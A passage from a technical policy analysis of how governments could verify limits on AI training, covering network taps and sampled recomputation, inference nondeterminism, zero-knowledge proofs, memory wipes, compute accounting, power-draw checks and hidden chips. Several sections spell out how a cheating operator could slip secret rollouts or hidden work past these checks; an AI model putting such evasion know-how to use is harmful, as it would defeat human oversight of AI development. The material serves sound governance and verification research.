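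### What the strategy still needs

A developer needs a pretrained model before it can do RL. If a restriction stopped new pretraining, companies would have to keep using their existing base models, and INTELLECT-2's results suggest that another round of RL on the same base can bring little improvement. Jaghouar and colleagues thought that bigger gains would need a better base model or better training tasks. They also suspected that earlier RL had made QwQ-32B harder to train stably.

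A shortage of new base models would probably hold developers back eventually, but it would be a mistake to rely on this, because it might have little effect on the next model or two. OpenAI's o1 is far more capable than GPT-4o, even though their pretraining losses are almost the same. Cursor also thought it worthwhile to increase RL twentyfold on the same base model.

A developer using this strategy would also have to evade checks on the servers. A bandwidth cap alone wouldn't catch it, because a device that only counts bytes can't distinguish a rollout from an answer to a customer. But if the verifier reruns a sample of requests on the declared model, rollouts from a different and constantly changing model shouldn't match. The developer could then use only what the checks miss, which Clymer puts at about 1% of output for current prototypes. Keeping one rollout in a hundred is far below anything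 Xu and colleagues tried. Clymer has since become more optimistic that stricter checks could be ready on short notice.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated frontier-scale RL with most chips behind a tight cap, a small share doing the updates and a verifier checking the output. Each part has worked separately, mostly on small models and maths problems with clear answers. Combining them could well reveal problems, since a developer under a tight cap would face stale weights, heavy selection and too few chips for updates all at once. Still, the companies with the most to gain from solving these problems know far more about large-scale RL than anyone who publishes.

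For a domestic restriction, the wording of the rule matters more than the cables. A rule allowing "inference only" would permit rollouts, because generating them is inference. The AI Futures Project's rule that chips must serve outside customers would forbid them, provided auditors could check who requested the outputs. Between rival states, the effectiveness of that rule would depend on how little the technical checks let through.

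## Recording network traffic and recomputing a sample

Rerunning a sample of requests on the declared model could expose the secret rollouts that a bandwidth cap lets through, but the verifier first needs a reliable record of the traffic in and out of the servers.

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes such a system in detail. He works at MIRI and has in mind a treaty between rivals such as the United States and China. The procedure has five steps:

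1. The operator declares which model and code its servers run.
2. Devices called network taps copy all the data entering and leaving a group of servers. They turn each batch of data into a hash, a short string that serves as its fingerprint, and send only the hashes to the verifier.
3. The operator stores the original data, along with a list of which hashes belong to which request.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator has to bring the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check it against the hashes and run the requests again.
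5. If the outputs match and the rules allow the model, the facility reports only that the check succeeded. If they don't match, the two sides investigate.

Any change to the data would almost certainly change the hash, so the operator can't later replace the records with more innocent-looking ones. A well-designed hash also reveals practically nothing about the data, so the verifier can keep billions of hashes without reading anyone's conversations.

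An operator that can't produce the data behind a hash fails the check outright. A mismatch in the recomputed output is harder to interpret, because it could mean a false declaration or a faulty chip. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every bug as cheating, but that an operator could cheat with little risk if it could always blame bugs. He wants both sides to test the system for typical errors and agree on an investigation procedure beforehand, but doesn't say what that procedure should be.

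### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random. Each checked record has a 1 − *p* chance of being accurate, so the chance that all *n* are accurate is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If one record in 1,000 is false, a single check has a 99.9% chance of missing the fraud. The chance that 3,000 checks all miss it is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching the operator. Because the formula doesn't include the total number of records, 3,000 checks work as well on a billion records as on a million.

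| Records checked | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false | If 0.01% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

Sampling limits the share of false records but not their number. Cankaya's example fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, so even if only 0.01% of the records were false, there would be 1.7 million false records a day. An operator might go undetected for a day, but training takes longer, and a verifier who checked 3,000 records a day would have a 95% chance of catching the operator within ten days. This should deter anyone who badly wants to keep cheating secret, but it would do less to deter a government that planned to leave the agreement the next week.

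The checks need little computing power. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers 3,200 records of 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion weights for every token. Rerunning them would take about 3.8×10¹⁸ operations, which one H100 at 40% of its peak speed could do in under three hours.

### Why honest answers don't always repeat

All this assumes that an honest record passes and a false one fails. But the same model can give slightly different results for the same input, because computers round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. A computer that kept only three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000, get 1,004 and round it back to 1,000. Adding another 4 would again give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

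AI chips add up many numbers, rounding as they go, so the order of addition can slightly change the result. That order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is processing together. The same request may therefore produce slightly different numbers at a busy time than at a quiet one. Usually this makes no visible difference, but if two next words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

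A verifier could tolerate small differences, but a dishonest operator could use that tolerance to hide information. The 1% leakage in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* comes from this tolerance. DiFR, a 2025 method from Karvonen and colleagues, tolerates small differences and tests statistically whether the declared model produced the text.

Rinberg and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Karvonen's, got the figure below 0.5% for a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, convert this into about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a terabyte in under three days.

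Most of the variation isn't random. In his paper on exact verification, Cankaya ran the same inputs repeatedly and held constant the chip type, model weights, software versions, batch size and division of work among chips. The results were identical to the last bit for nearly all the models he tried, including versions of Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers, because their software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so an operator would need to record only one extra number at each step.

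Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. In a test on part of a model with 4 billion weights, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values. A verifier might therefore not need the operator's chips, but imitating them is slow. His figures imply that checking a daily sample of 3,200 ordinary records would take at least 30 server processors, and checking 32,000 very long ones a day would take nearly 3,000. The program doesn't yet cover the mixture-of-experts designs that most frontier models use, although real chips running such models repeated their results exactly.

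Operators could instead use software that gives the same result at any batch size. Cankaya cites a speed loss of about 20% for a 2025 version from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. The company has reportedly since cut the loss to about 5%, and DeepSeek describes the loss for its V4 model as minimal. Recording batch sizes adds less overhead and gives the verifier an extra check, because a false batch size would usually change the rounding.

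### How much leakage is too much

Clymer wants leakage below 0.01%, a hundredth of his estimate for current prototypes. A developer training on a hidden 5% of its compute could then get only one rollout in 10,000 out of the monitored servers. Published tests already show losses when developers keep one rollout in 16, so he thinks current methods fall far short of working with one in 10,000.

The exact threshold is a judgement, since nobody has tested selection this severe. Another reason to think 0.01% would be low enough is that it would add little to what the developer could generate on its hidden chips. If it used them only for rollouts, they could produce about 5% of what the whole fleet could. Leakage of 1% from the other 95% would add about 20% to that. Leakage of 0.01% would add about 0.2%, which is hardly worth the risk even if those rollouts were unusually good.

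Exact recomputation could reach this level in theory. If 30,000 randomly chosen records all passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.01% of all records were false. Recomputing that many records like those in Cankaya's example would take one H100 about 25 hours. The statistical methods can't reach this level just by checking more records, because each record that passes may still contain some hidden information.

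Recomputation also makes a bandwidth cap much more effective. If a rack may send 10 MB per second but only 1% of that can escape the checks, its secret traffic can't exceed 100 KB per second. By the earlier estimate for a model with a trillion weights, even compressed pretraining would then take about 900 times as long, instead of about ten times under the cap alone. If only 0.01% could escape, the limit would be 1 KB per second.

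These limits apply only to data leaving the rack. Nobody can recompute the text or pictures that users submit, and Cankaya and colleagues leave such inputs unrestricted. New weights might therefore still enter as fast as the cap allows, so the verifier would be relying on rollouts being hard to get back out.

### What engineers have built and costed

A data centre exchanges data with the outside world through relatively few cables, so taps at its edge are cheap. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that the parts to tap a centre with 200,000 chips would cost $885,000, even if the centre had a hundred times as much traffic as its customers need. That is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost. The $885,000 excludes engineers, installation and guards, but these would have to cost about a hundred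 times as much as the parts to bring the total to 1%.

Taps at the building's edge can't record the gradients that racks exchange inside it. An operator could still train a model there, and the taps would only make it harder to get the results out. To slow the training itself, a government would have to put taps around much smaller groups of servers or combine the edge taps with caps on each rack. Cankaya's system overview suggests tapping groups of a few hundred chips.

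Taps on the fast internal networks would cost more. Cankaya estimates that tapping the network that carries stored files would cost 0.3% to 0.5% as much as the data centre, and tapping the optical cables between groups of chips 0.2% to 1.5%. He expects the taps on the optical cables to capture only random samples, because the chips exchange so much traffic. Copper links inside racks are harder still to tap, and he thinks manufacturing taps for them could not start for at least a year. As of November 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found no published design that fingerprints a model's internal numbers as they cross the network.

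Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a gateway for the edge of a data centre. It fingerprints the contents of messages and rewrites the parts of their packaging where an operator could hide information. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Simple glass splitters copy the light in the fibres, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends.

The operator would have to store everything that the gateway fingerprints. For 100,000 chips working at full capacity, the designers estimate that this would take 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate is deliberately high, as it assumes very wasteful packaging of each token.

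They expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. So far they have only a design and a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. Their example data centre would send 40 GB a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Companies already sell high-speed traffic equipment, and the German stock exchange uses similar taps to monitor trading, but nobody has shown that the complete gateway works.

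Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests of the fingerprinting step on real equipment. On a server with 32 processor cores, the two fastest methods kept up with a 400-gigabit link when the data came in packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but no method kept up with packets of 512 bytes or less. A network processor of the kind that might enforce bandwidth caps reached only about 162 gigabits a second.

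That is still more than enough for a rack capped at 10 MB per second, which is 0.08 gigabits per second, or about 2,000 times less than the network processor handled. Fingerprinting should be easy, then, on the links that matter most for an inference-only rule. But the fastest methods use a secret key. This suits a device that the verifier controls, but it doesn't fit well with Cankaya's design, in which the operator recomputes every fingerprint to make sure nothing else is leaving.

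### Keeping the operator's secrets

Recomputation requires the model's weights, its code and its users' prompts, which the operator most wants to keep from rivals. Within one country, auditors could work inside the company under a legal duty of confidentiality. Between rival states, the operator's most valuable software has to run on computers that the verifier trusts.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Cankaya agrees, noting that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics for nuclear inspections and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He proposes that the operator, the verifier and a third party each supply a small cluster. The clusters would sit in a sealed area inside the operator's data centre, perhaps filling only three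 racks. All three would receive the same data, and no result would leave the area unless the clusters agreed on it.

The verifier's cluster might still leak secrets, though the weights may be the easiest to protect because they are so large. At one kilobit a second, sending out a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years. But a valuable idea about training might fill only a few pages, which would take a minute or two to send, and a sensitive prompt could be a single sentence.

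*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) suggests a way for the verifier to learn less. The operator first commits to a fixed model and its code. It must then show that it can reproduce each output from the model, the code and a small input, using little compute. Ordinary inference can pass this test, but Reuter and colleagues argue that frontier training can't, even if a developer designs algorithms specifically to pass it.

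A million tokens of text take up about 2 MB, while the data needed to resume training a very large model might fill 10 to 20 TB, at least five million times as much. Producing a final checkpoint also takes trillions of tokens and the compute to process them. The verifier could therefore check the size of the inputs and the amount of computation without reading the text or the weights.

Reinforcement learning is a harder case because each rollout on its own is ordinary inference on a fixed model. The rule would need to limit how often an operator could register new weights, or let it register only approved models. Otherwise, a developer could register every new version of the model and pass every check. If the verifier can't see the weights, it also needs another way to tell an approved model from one still in training.

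### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator show that a registered model produced a particular output without revealing the weights. The verifier could check the proof mathematically, so the two sides wouldn't need a shared facility. The problem is that making the proof takes a lot of computing.

Cankaya reports that zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Running the model on those tokens at 40% of the chip's peak speed would take a little under half a second, so the proof took about 2,000 times as long. In 2026, a non-specialist measured a ratio of over a million with tiny models. That test proved one new token at a time and reproduced the chip's exact rounding, which probably explains part of the difference.

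The experimenter argued that proofs might be practical even if they took a million times as much compute as the original work, because the operator would have to prove only the tokens that the verifier picked. With 0.1% of a data centre's compute, it could prove one token in a billion. A cheating operator could then expect to falsify about a billion tokens, only a few gigabytes of text, before the verifier caught it.

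Specialists reportedly objected that each proof would have to cover all the earlier tokens in the conversation, which could require another 10,000 times more computation. The experimenter replied that the operator could fingerprint the model's intermediate results and prove a single step from them. But then each false step could hide about 30 KB instead of one token, and the total hidden data would rise to tens of terabytes. The experimenter still thought this tolerable, but it looks less so given how much data reinforcement learning needs, since 30 TB could hold about 15 trillion tokens of rollouts.

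Cankaya's own estimate avoids this problem because it is based on proving whole requests. At zkLLM's speed, 100 chips out of 200,000 could make about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out a false share above 0.028%. Reaching Clymer's 0.01% would take about 280 chips. If proving time keeps growing with the square root of the model's size, as it did in zkLLM's tests, a model a hundred times larger would need about 2,800 chips, or 1.4% of the fleet. That is a long extrapolation, and real requests are often longer than 2,048 tokens. Still, the computing power needed for the proofs no longer looks like a decisive objection.

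Exactness may be the more serious obstacle. These proofs work best with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes sampled proofs for models with up to 70 billion weights, cautions that proving its own version of a computation isn't evidence that the chip ran the original. In the small experiment, switching to whole numbers made the proofs about ten times faster but left room to hide about 0.3 bits per token. The experimenter guessed that this was around a tenth of what the text itself could carry, or a thousand times Clymer's threshold. Cankaya considers exact rounding inside such a proof an open problem.

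Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that proofs could also cover training. The operator of a permitted training run would then not have to let the verifier rerun part of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how such a rerun could use saved checkpoints, with limits on the training data, code and compute to make a false history harder to construct. Cankaya tested exact repetition only for inference. It may be harder for training, which more often uses operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

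### What could be ready within months

Clymer originally allowed a year to prepare for recomputation and wasn't sure that leakage could fall below 1%. He later said he expected prototypes of some of the stricter checks within a few months. Cankaya's results on exact repetition support Clymer's later, more optimistic view, at least for models and software like those Cankaya tested.

Setting this up for a rule within one country would probably take roughly three to six months. Companies could start recording batch sizes and software versions almost immediately. Ordinary servers could fingerprint the traffic on capped links, and auditors could rerun several thousand records a day inside the company. Much of the work would be explaining traffic other than model-generated text, such as file transfers, maintenance messages and programs run by AI agents. Cankaya himself asks how much of this traffic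 an operator could realistically account for.

A version that could withstand a rival government would probably take more than a year from today. Engineers would have to build the gateways and sealed facilities and let skilled attackers try to defeat them. Inspectors would also need to guard every data centre against hidden connections, including radio signals and signals sent through the power lines. Governments could do most of this before reaching an agreement, which might shorten the wait afterwards to months. Exact zero-knowledge proofs for frontier models still require research, so a government shouldn't plan on having them by any particular date.

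## Wiping memory and accounting for computing capacity

Recomputation and bandwidth caps control what leaves a rack, but an operator could still keep a secret model in the rack's memory and continue training it. If a verifier regularly wiped that memory and reloaded only approved weights, the operator would lose all secret training progress since the last wipe, except what they had already sent out through the capped links.

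Wiping memory is a second safeguard, because real recomputation checks let some unapproved results leave the rack. If the checks were perfect, wiping would add little. Cankaya treats it as an optional addition to network taps.

### Proving that memory is empty

A dishonest operator could program its machines to report that their memory is empty. The verifier therefore makes the operator fill it with other data, leaving no room for a model. Researchers call this a proof of secure erasure, and Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how it works.

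1. The verifier sends a random seed, and the machine uses it to fill every location with data that takes a long time to compute.
2. The verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations.
3. It accepts only correct answers that arrive within a time limit too short for the machine to compute the data again.

The verifier could instead send all the data itself, but sending the 500 TB that a rack can store would take nearly three hours over a 400-gigabit link.

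To generate the data, the machine treats its memory as a graph with a node for each 32-byte piece, called a label. Arrows lead into each node from its "parents", and the machine computes the label of node *n* by hashing its number together with its parents' labels:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. Nobody can compute a label without first computing all the labels that lead to it. The verifier has the same seed, so it can work out the answers it needs without storing the whole graph.

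Labels near the start of the graph take only a few hashes to recompute, so a cheater could discard them and store something else in their place. The machine therefore stores only "robust" labels, which take at least γ hashes to recompute, and discards the others after using them. The check is secure if *q*, the number of hashes a cheater can compute within the time limit, is less than γ.

Amodo Design measured 40.9 million hashes a second on its server's main processor and assumed a time limit of one millisecond, so *q*, the number of hashes the processor can compute in that time, is 40,900. Its graphs need γ to be a power of two, so γ is 65,536, the next one above *q*. An operator whose hardware was secretly more than 60% faster could cheat unless the verifier chose a larger γ. The time limit is deliberately generous, since reading memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast network switches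 add microseconds.

A time limit this long can't show where an answer came from. Cankaya estimates that reading another server's memory over a fast network takes one to two microseconds, and that a small read from a very fast disk takes about three on average. The verifier therefore has to wipe all connected devices at the same time, including their disks, or disconnect them. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

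Asking the questions should be quick. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer considers a rack of 100 chips with 192 GB of memory each and wants to leave too little room for even a 1 GB model, which would fill about 0.005% of the memory. By the usual sampling formula, a verifier would need about 58,000 random questions to have a 95% chance of noticing a gap that small. Even at one question per millisecond, this would take about a minute. The verifier can compute the correct answers beforehand.

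### What Amodo tested

Amodo first ran the protocol on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Its engineers built a stripped-down version of Linux without even display drivers. They put the wiping program inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, because an ordinary program can't fill all of a computer's memory. The operating system reserves some and moves data around. When the engineers overwrote the wrong part, the machine crashed. They eventually wiped more than 1,900 MB of the Pi's 2 GB of memory, along with all of an attached solid-state drive.

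They then measured hashing speeds on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and a 32-core AMD processor. They chose a hash called BLAKE3 for the H200s' memory and one based on AES encryption for the main processor's memory and the disks. Each hash runs fast on the hardware it was chosen for, which makes it harder for a cheat to use the H200s to recompute labels that belong in the main processor's memory.

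Filling 130 GiB takes about 4.4 billion robust labels. To get them from a single large graph, the processor would have to compute 9.1 trillion labels, which would take about 61 hours. Amodo instead divided the memory into chunks, each with its own smaller graph. A chunk of 65,536 labels holds only 2 MiB, and its graph needs far fewer labels that the machine later discards. For the H200s' memory, Amodo used a γ of 32,768.

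Scaled up to one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, the results imply that a wipe without disks would take 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes. This figure corrects Amodo's original calculation, which left out part of the requirement to store only robust labels. Trays can fill their memory in parallel, so a whole rack might not take much longer.

Disks are much slower. Amodo filled a 1 TB drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second. After about 12 GiB the speed fell sharply, probably because the drive had used up the small, fast area that handles short bursts. Filling the drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, at an average of 160 MiB per second. Amodo estimates that a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage could take more than 24 hours to fill.

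That estimate is weak evidence about real data centres. It multiplies the time for one drive by fifteen, as if the system had to fill its storage one terabyte at a time. At the advertised speed, 15 TB would take about an hour. Amodo hasn't tested several drives in parallel, and neither GB200 figure comes from wiping a GB200. Cankaya also gives tens of minutes for memory and hours for disks, but he relies on Amodo's work.

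The memory left unwiped may be a bigger problem than the time a wipe takes. The wipe left up to 5% of the Pi's memory untouched, a thousand times the share Clymer would allow. Amodo Design thinks a minimal Linux system could leave less than 1 GiB on larger machines, although the AI chips' drivers still have to fit into that space. If this means 1 GiB per tray, an 18-tray rack could keep 18 GiB, enough for a small model. Solid-state drives also contain spare storage that the computer can't normally reach, and network switches have their own memory. For reasons like these, Clymer rated memory wipes "maybe impractical" even with a year's preparation.

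### Keeping disks out of the rack

The most promising remedy is to remove the disks. A rack that serves customers needs a copy of the model in memory but doesn't need to store it permanently. After each wipe, the rack could reload an approved model from the same kind of trusted server that would supply new models under a bandwidth cap. By Amodo's estimate, this would cut a wipe from more than a day to about 43 minutes. Amodo lists separating storage from the trays as a question for further work, along with writing to several disks at once and wiping only part of a system each time.

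The verifier might also speed up the memory wipe by reusing the fast back-end cables that a bandwidth cap leaves unplugged. At 3.6 TB per second, these cables could fill a rack's 13.5 TB of fast memory in about four seconds. The verifier's equipment would have to produce random data at that speed, so a wipe that takes minutes is more realistic. Inspectors could also cut the rack's power, which would erase ordinary memory, but they would have to look for hidden batteries and storage.

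### How often to wipe

Clymer proposes wiping memory every few minutes to stop a developer from secretly delivering new weights for reinforcement learning. At 100 KB per second, the 3 GB in his example would take more than eight hours to arrive, so frequent wipes would erase the data long before it all arrived. To get a model through in about a minute, the developer would have to split it into independent pieces of around 5 MB. Clymer knows of no work that has split a near-frontier model so finely, but he sees no strong argument that it is impossible.

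A 43-minute wipe can't meet that schedule. The table shows how much computing time would be lost to less frequent wipes and how much data could enter the rack between them.

| Running time between wipes | Time lost to 43-minute wipes | Data in at 100 KB per second | Data in at 10 MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 90% | 30 MB | 3 GB |
| 1 hour | 42% | 360 MB | 36 GB |
| 8 hours | 8% | 2.9 GB | 288 GB |
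| 24 hours | 3% | 8.6 GB | 864 GB |

With the tight cap, a wipe every eight hours would be enough to stop Clymer's 3 GB model and would take up about 8% of the rack's time. Wiping every few minutes would matter mainly if developers learned to work with much smaller pieces.

Even daily wipes could seriously obstruct pretraining under the looser cap. Low-communication training relies on small updates, but these add up, and after thousands of steps almost every weight has changed. A wiped rack goes back to the approved model, so it would need all the accumulated changes again before it could continue training. For a model with a trillion weights, sending these changes at 10 MB per second would take about 28 hours, even at one byte per weight, so a rack that the verifier wiped every day would never receive them all before the next wipe.

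Smaller changes, such as LoRA's add-on matrices, could still get through. For a model with 7 billion weights, these matrices might take up about 400 MB. Sending them would take 40 seconds at 10 MB per second, so hourly wipes would barely slow the transfer. At 100 KB per second, it would take about 67 minutes, and hourly wipes would stop it. Wipes and bandwidth caps therefore work much better together, and a verifier that could wipe only a few times a day would need a tighter cap.

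### Checking that approved work fills the servers

A verifier could instead try to show that approved work leaves the servers no capacity for anything else. Clymer calls this proof of work or proof of memory, depending on which resource the verifier counts. The verifier recomputes a sample of requests to confirm that the declared model answered them, and measures the chip time or memory each one needs. It then uses the sample to estimate the total for all requests and compares this with what the servers could have provided.

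Suppose 1,000 chips handle 10 million requests in a day. The chips provide 24,000 chip-hours. If the sampled requests need 8.1 chip-seconds each on average, the declared work accounts for 22,500 chip-hours, or about 94% of the capacity. The developer could have used the other 6% for secret rollouts.

Clymer sets the threshold at 95% because he assumes that a developer might have another 5% of its compute in hidden data centres. If the verifier can account for 95% of the monitored compute, the unaccounted remainder is about as large as the hidden compute, so it can at most roughly double the developer's capacity for secret work. Accounting for 99% would reduce the total compute available for secret work from just under 10% to about 6%. Tighter accounting therefore helps less and less unless inspectors also find more of the hidden chips. If only 1% were hidden, the equivalent threshold would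 be 99%.

The two kinds of proof don't limit secret work equally well. In Clymer's 100-chip rack, 5% of the memory is 960 GB, enough to hold a model with 480 billion weights at two bytes each. Each rollout in progress also needs working memory, which limits how many can run at once. But a small model could do a lot of computing in 960 GB, so accounting for 95% of the memory doesn't guarantee that approved work used 95% of the compute.

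### How small errors hide a lot of computing

A verifier can easily count chips, but knowing how much work they should be able to do is much harder. In the example above, if each request needed 5% less chip time than the verifier measured, the unexplained share would be 11% instead of 6%.

The operator has a reason to encourage such errors. If its software served requests 20% faster than the verifier's, the declared work would take only 83% of the time the verifier calculated. The servers could look fully occupied while a sixth of their time was free. Prompts that share an opening cause a similar problem, because the operator can process that opening once and reuse the result.

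Exact recomputation should help, because small rounding differences reveal how many requests a chip processed together and which software it used. Cankaya suggests using this information to simulate how busy the hardware was. The verifier could then time the operator's set-up without having to guess what it was.

An honest operator's servers also have spare capacity. Demand falls at night, and generating text often leaves much of a chip's arithmetic hardware idle because the chip is waiting for data from memory. The operator would have to switch off spare chips or fill them with harmless work that the verifier could check.

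A power meter can miss hidden computing, even though every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much it could miss on A100 chips. The main difficulty is that the energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved. At 16-bit precision, declared work used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule per operation. A cheat can choose data that makes its declared work use less energy, then use the energy saved for hidden work. In a test of this method, hidden operations equal to 41% of the chip's capacity ran without raising total energy use above what honest work could have used.

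In the worst case they calculated, hidden work could reach 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as the 16-bit operations used to define its capacity. This worst case assumes that the hidden work multiplies zeros, which takes very little energy but is useless. Real 8-bit work from a language model used about five times as much energy per operation.

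Further checks reduced the worst case considerably.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the precision of the declared work | 116% |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it | 34% |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much as the language-model work tested | 7.1% |
| Also that the chip can't have the low idle power of a cold chip | 5.9% |

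Even the last figure narrowly misses Clymer's target. Rerunning the work helps little unless the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed during the original run, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method for checking this is ready to use. They calculate that a trusted reading of the power used for everything except computing could bring the figure down to 3%. But they used the chip's own energy counter and tested chips individually, and an outside meter on a whole data centre would probably be less precise.

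Electrical measurements may be better at identifying the type of work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a classifier that used a chip's supply current to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for families of models it hadn't seen. This could expose hidden pretraining, but it is less useful for detecting secret rollouts, because they are also inference.

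### Has anyone reached 95%?

No published prototype appears to have met the standard. Clymer promised a follow-up on proof of work and memory, but it doesn't seem to have been published. He later added a note to his original post saying proof of memory was "probably workable". Cankaya mentions work, still unpublished when he wrote, on filling a server's memory and requiring it to answer queries by a deadline.

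Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested some of the building blocks on real chips. They gave a T4, a small older Nvidia chip, puzzles that it could solve only by trying many inputs. The chip took longer when it was also running a language model, and longer still with a larger one. They also designed a test that uses how quickly the chip can use a block of data to check whether the data is still in the chip's own memory. Both methods could reveal that a chip was doing something else. But Monfared and colleagues present them as rough indicators, don't claim they would withstand someone determined to cheat, and give no error rates that could be compared with 95%.

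The theory is also at an early stage. *notes on software based compute usage verification* sketches a way to prove that a chip is doing nothing by keeping its memory full and constantly querying it. Extending this to useful work would require disguising the program from the machine running it, which would take an enormous amount of computation. The author warns that the note probably contains major errors and suggests a simpler arrangement where American and Chinese technicians set up each chip together in a data centre in Greenland.

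Within one country, auditors could avoid some of these problems by inspecting the company's serving software and timing it on the company's own machines. They could probably produce rough accounts of chip time within a few months, but getting the error below 5% would be much harder, especially while customer demand and the software kept changing. Wiping memory without disks looks closer to working, but someone still has to demonstrate it on a full rack and show how much data survives.

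## Computing power outside the restriction

A verifier that can account for 95% of the work on known servers may still miss servers that are secret, belong to a military that the rules exempt, or are in a country that never signed the agreement. Such servers limit how much even a perfect restriction could slow training.

### Why a small share matters

Suppose a fraction *u* of a developer's computing power escapes a restriction that makes the rest *s* times slower. Then:

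capacity left = u + (1 − u)/s

slowdown = 1 ÷ capacity left, which can never exceed 1/u

With Clymer's 5%, the limit is 20. With 0.1%, it is 1,000.

| Slowdown of the restricted chips | Overall, if 5% escapes | If 1% escapes | If 0.1% escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 times | 9 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 17 times | 50 times | 91 times |
| 1,000 times | 20 times | 91 times | 500 times |
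| Stopped completely | 20 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

Making a restriction ten times stricter can therefore add little to the overall slowdown. If 5% of computing power escapes the restriction, slowing the monitored chips 1,000-fold instead of 100-fold only raises the overall slowdown from 17-fold to 20-fold. A government in that position would do better to look for the unmonitored chips.

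The formula treats all of a developer's computing as one pool, which makes the restriction look more effective than it would be. OpenAI's final training runs probably used about 5% of its compute in 2025. If a similar company had 5% of its chips outside the restriction, it could do its next final run on them at full speed. It would lose most of its experiments, which would set back later models.

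### A share of what?

Clymer thinks it would be hard to know whether the Chinese government had diverted 5% of China's compute to covert data centres (*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*).

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's chips. The project estimates that if the United States carried out the plan competently, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) without giving unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader quotes this estimate in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*.

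These estimates are closer than they look because China has only a small part of the world's compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) draws on Epoch AI data that attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or about 5.5%. If that is right, 5% of China's chips is about 0.3% of the world's, well inside the AI Futures Project's range of 0.1% to 1.4%. A Chinese project that kept an amount in that range would have about 2% to 25% of the country's former capacity.

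The thousandfold limit is misleading because it is measured against all the world's chips, and no developer has them all. A hidden project with 0.1% of those chips would have about 20,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025, about 85 times as many.

Percentages of China's chips are easily confused with percentages of the world's. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the hidden part as 1.5% of China's own chips, which would be far more reassuring than 1.4% of the world's. The AI Futures Project's median for the hidden project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents before allowing for detection, more than Epoch AI attributes to China today. That many chips can be a small percentage only if the world's stock has grown enormously by the time of the deal.

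China's total computing power is also uncertain, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered. If China has twice as many chips as Epoch AI estimates, a given number of hidden chips is half as large a share of its total.

### Are chips like missiles?

Clymer bases his 5% figure on the record of intelligence agencies, which he says have counted covert assets such as tanks and warheads with a median error of 15%. He expects compute to be easier to count than missiles. He doesn't break the 15% down by weapon, country or decade, so it is hard to know how far to rely on it.

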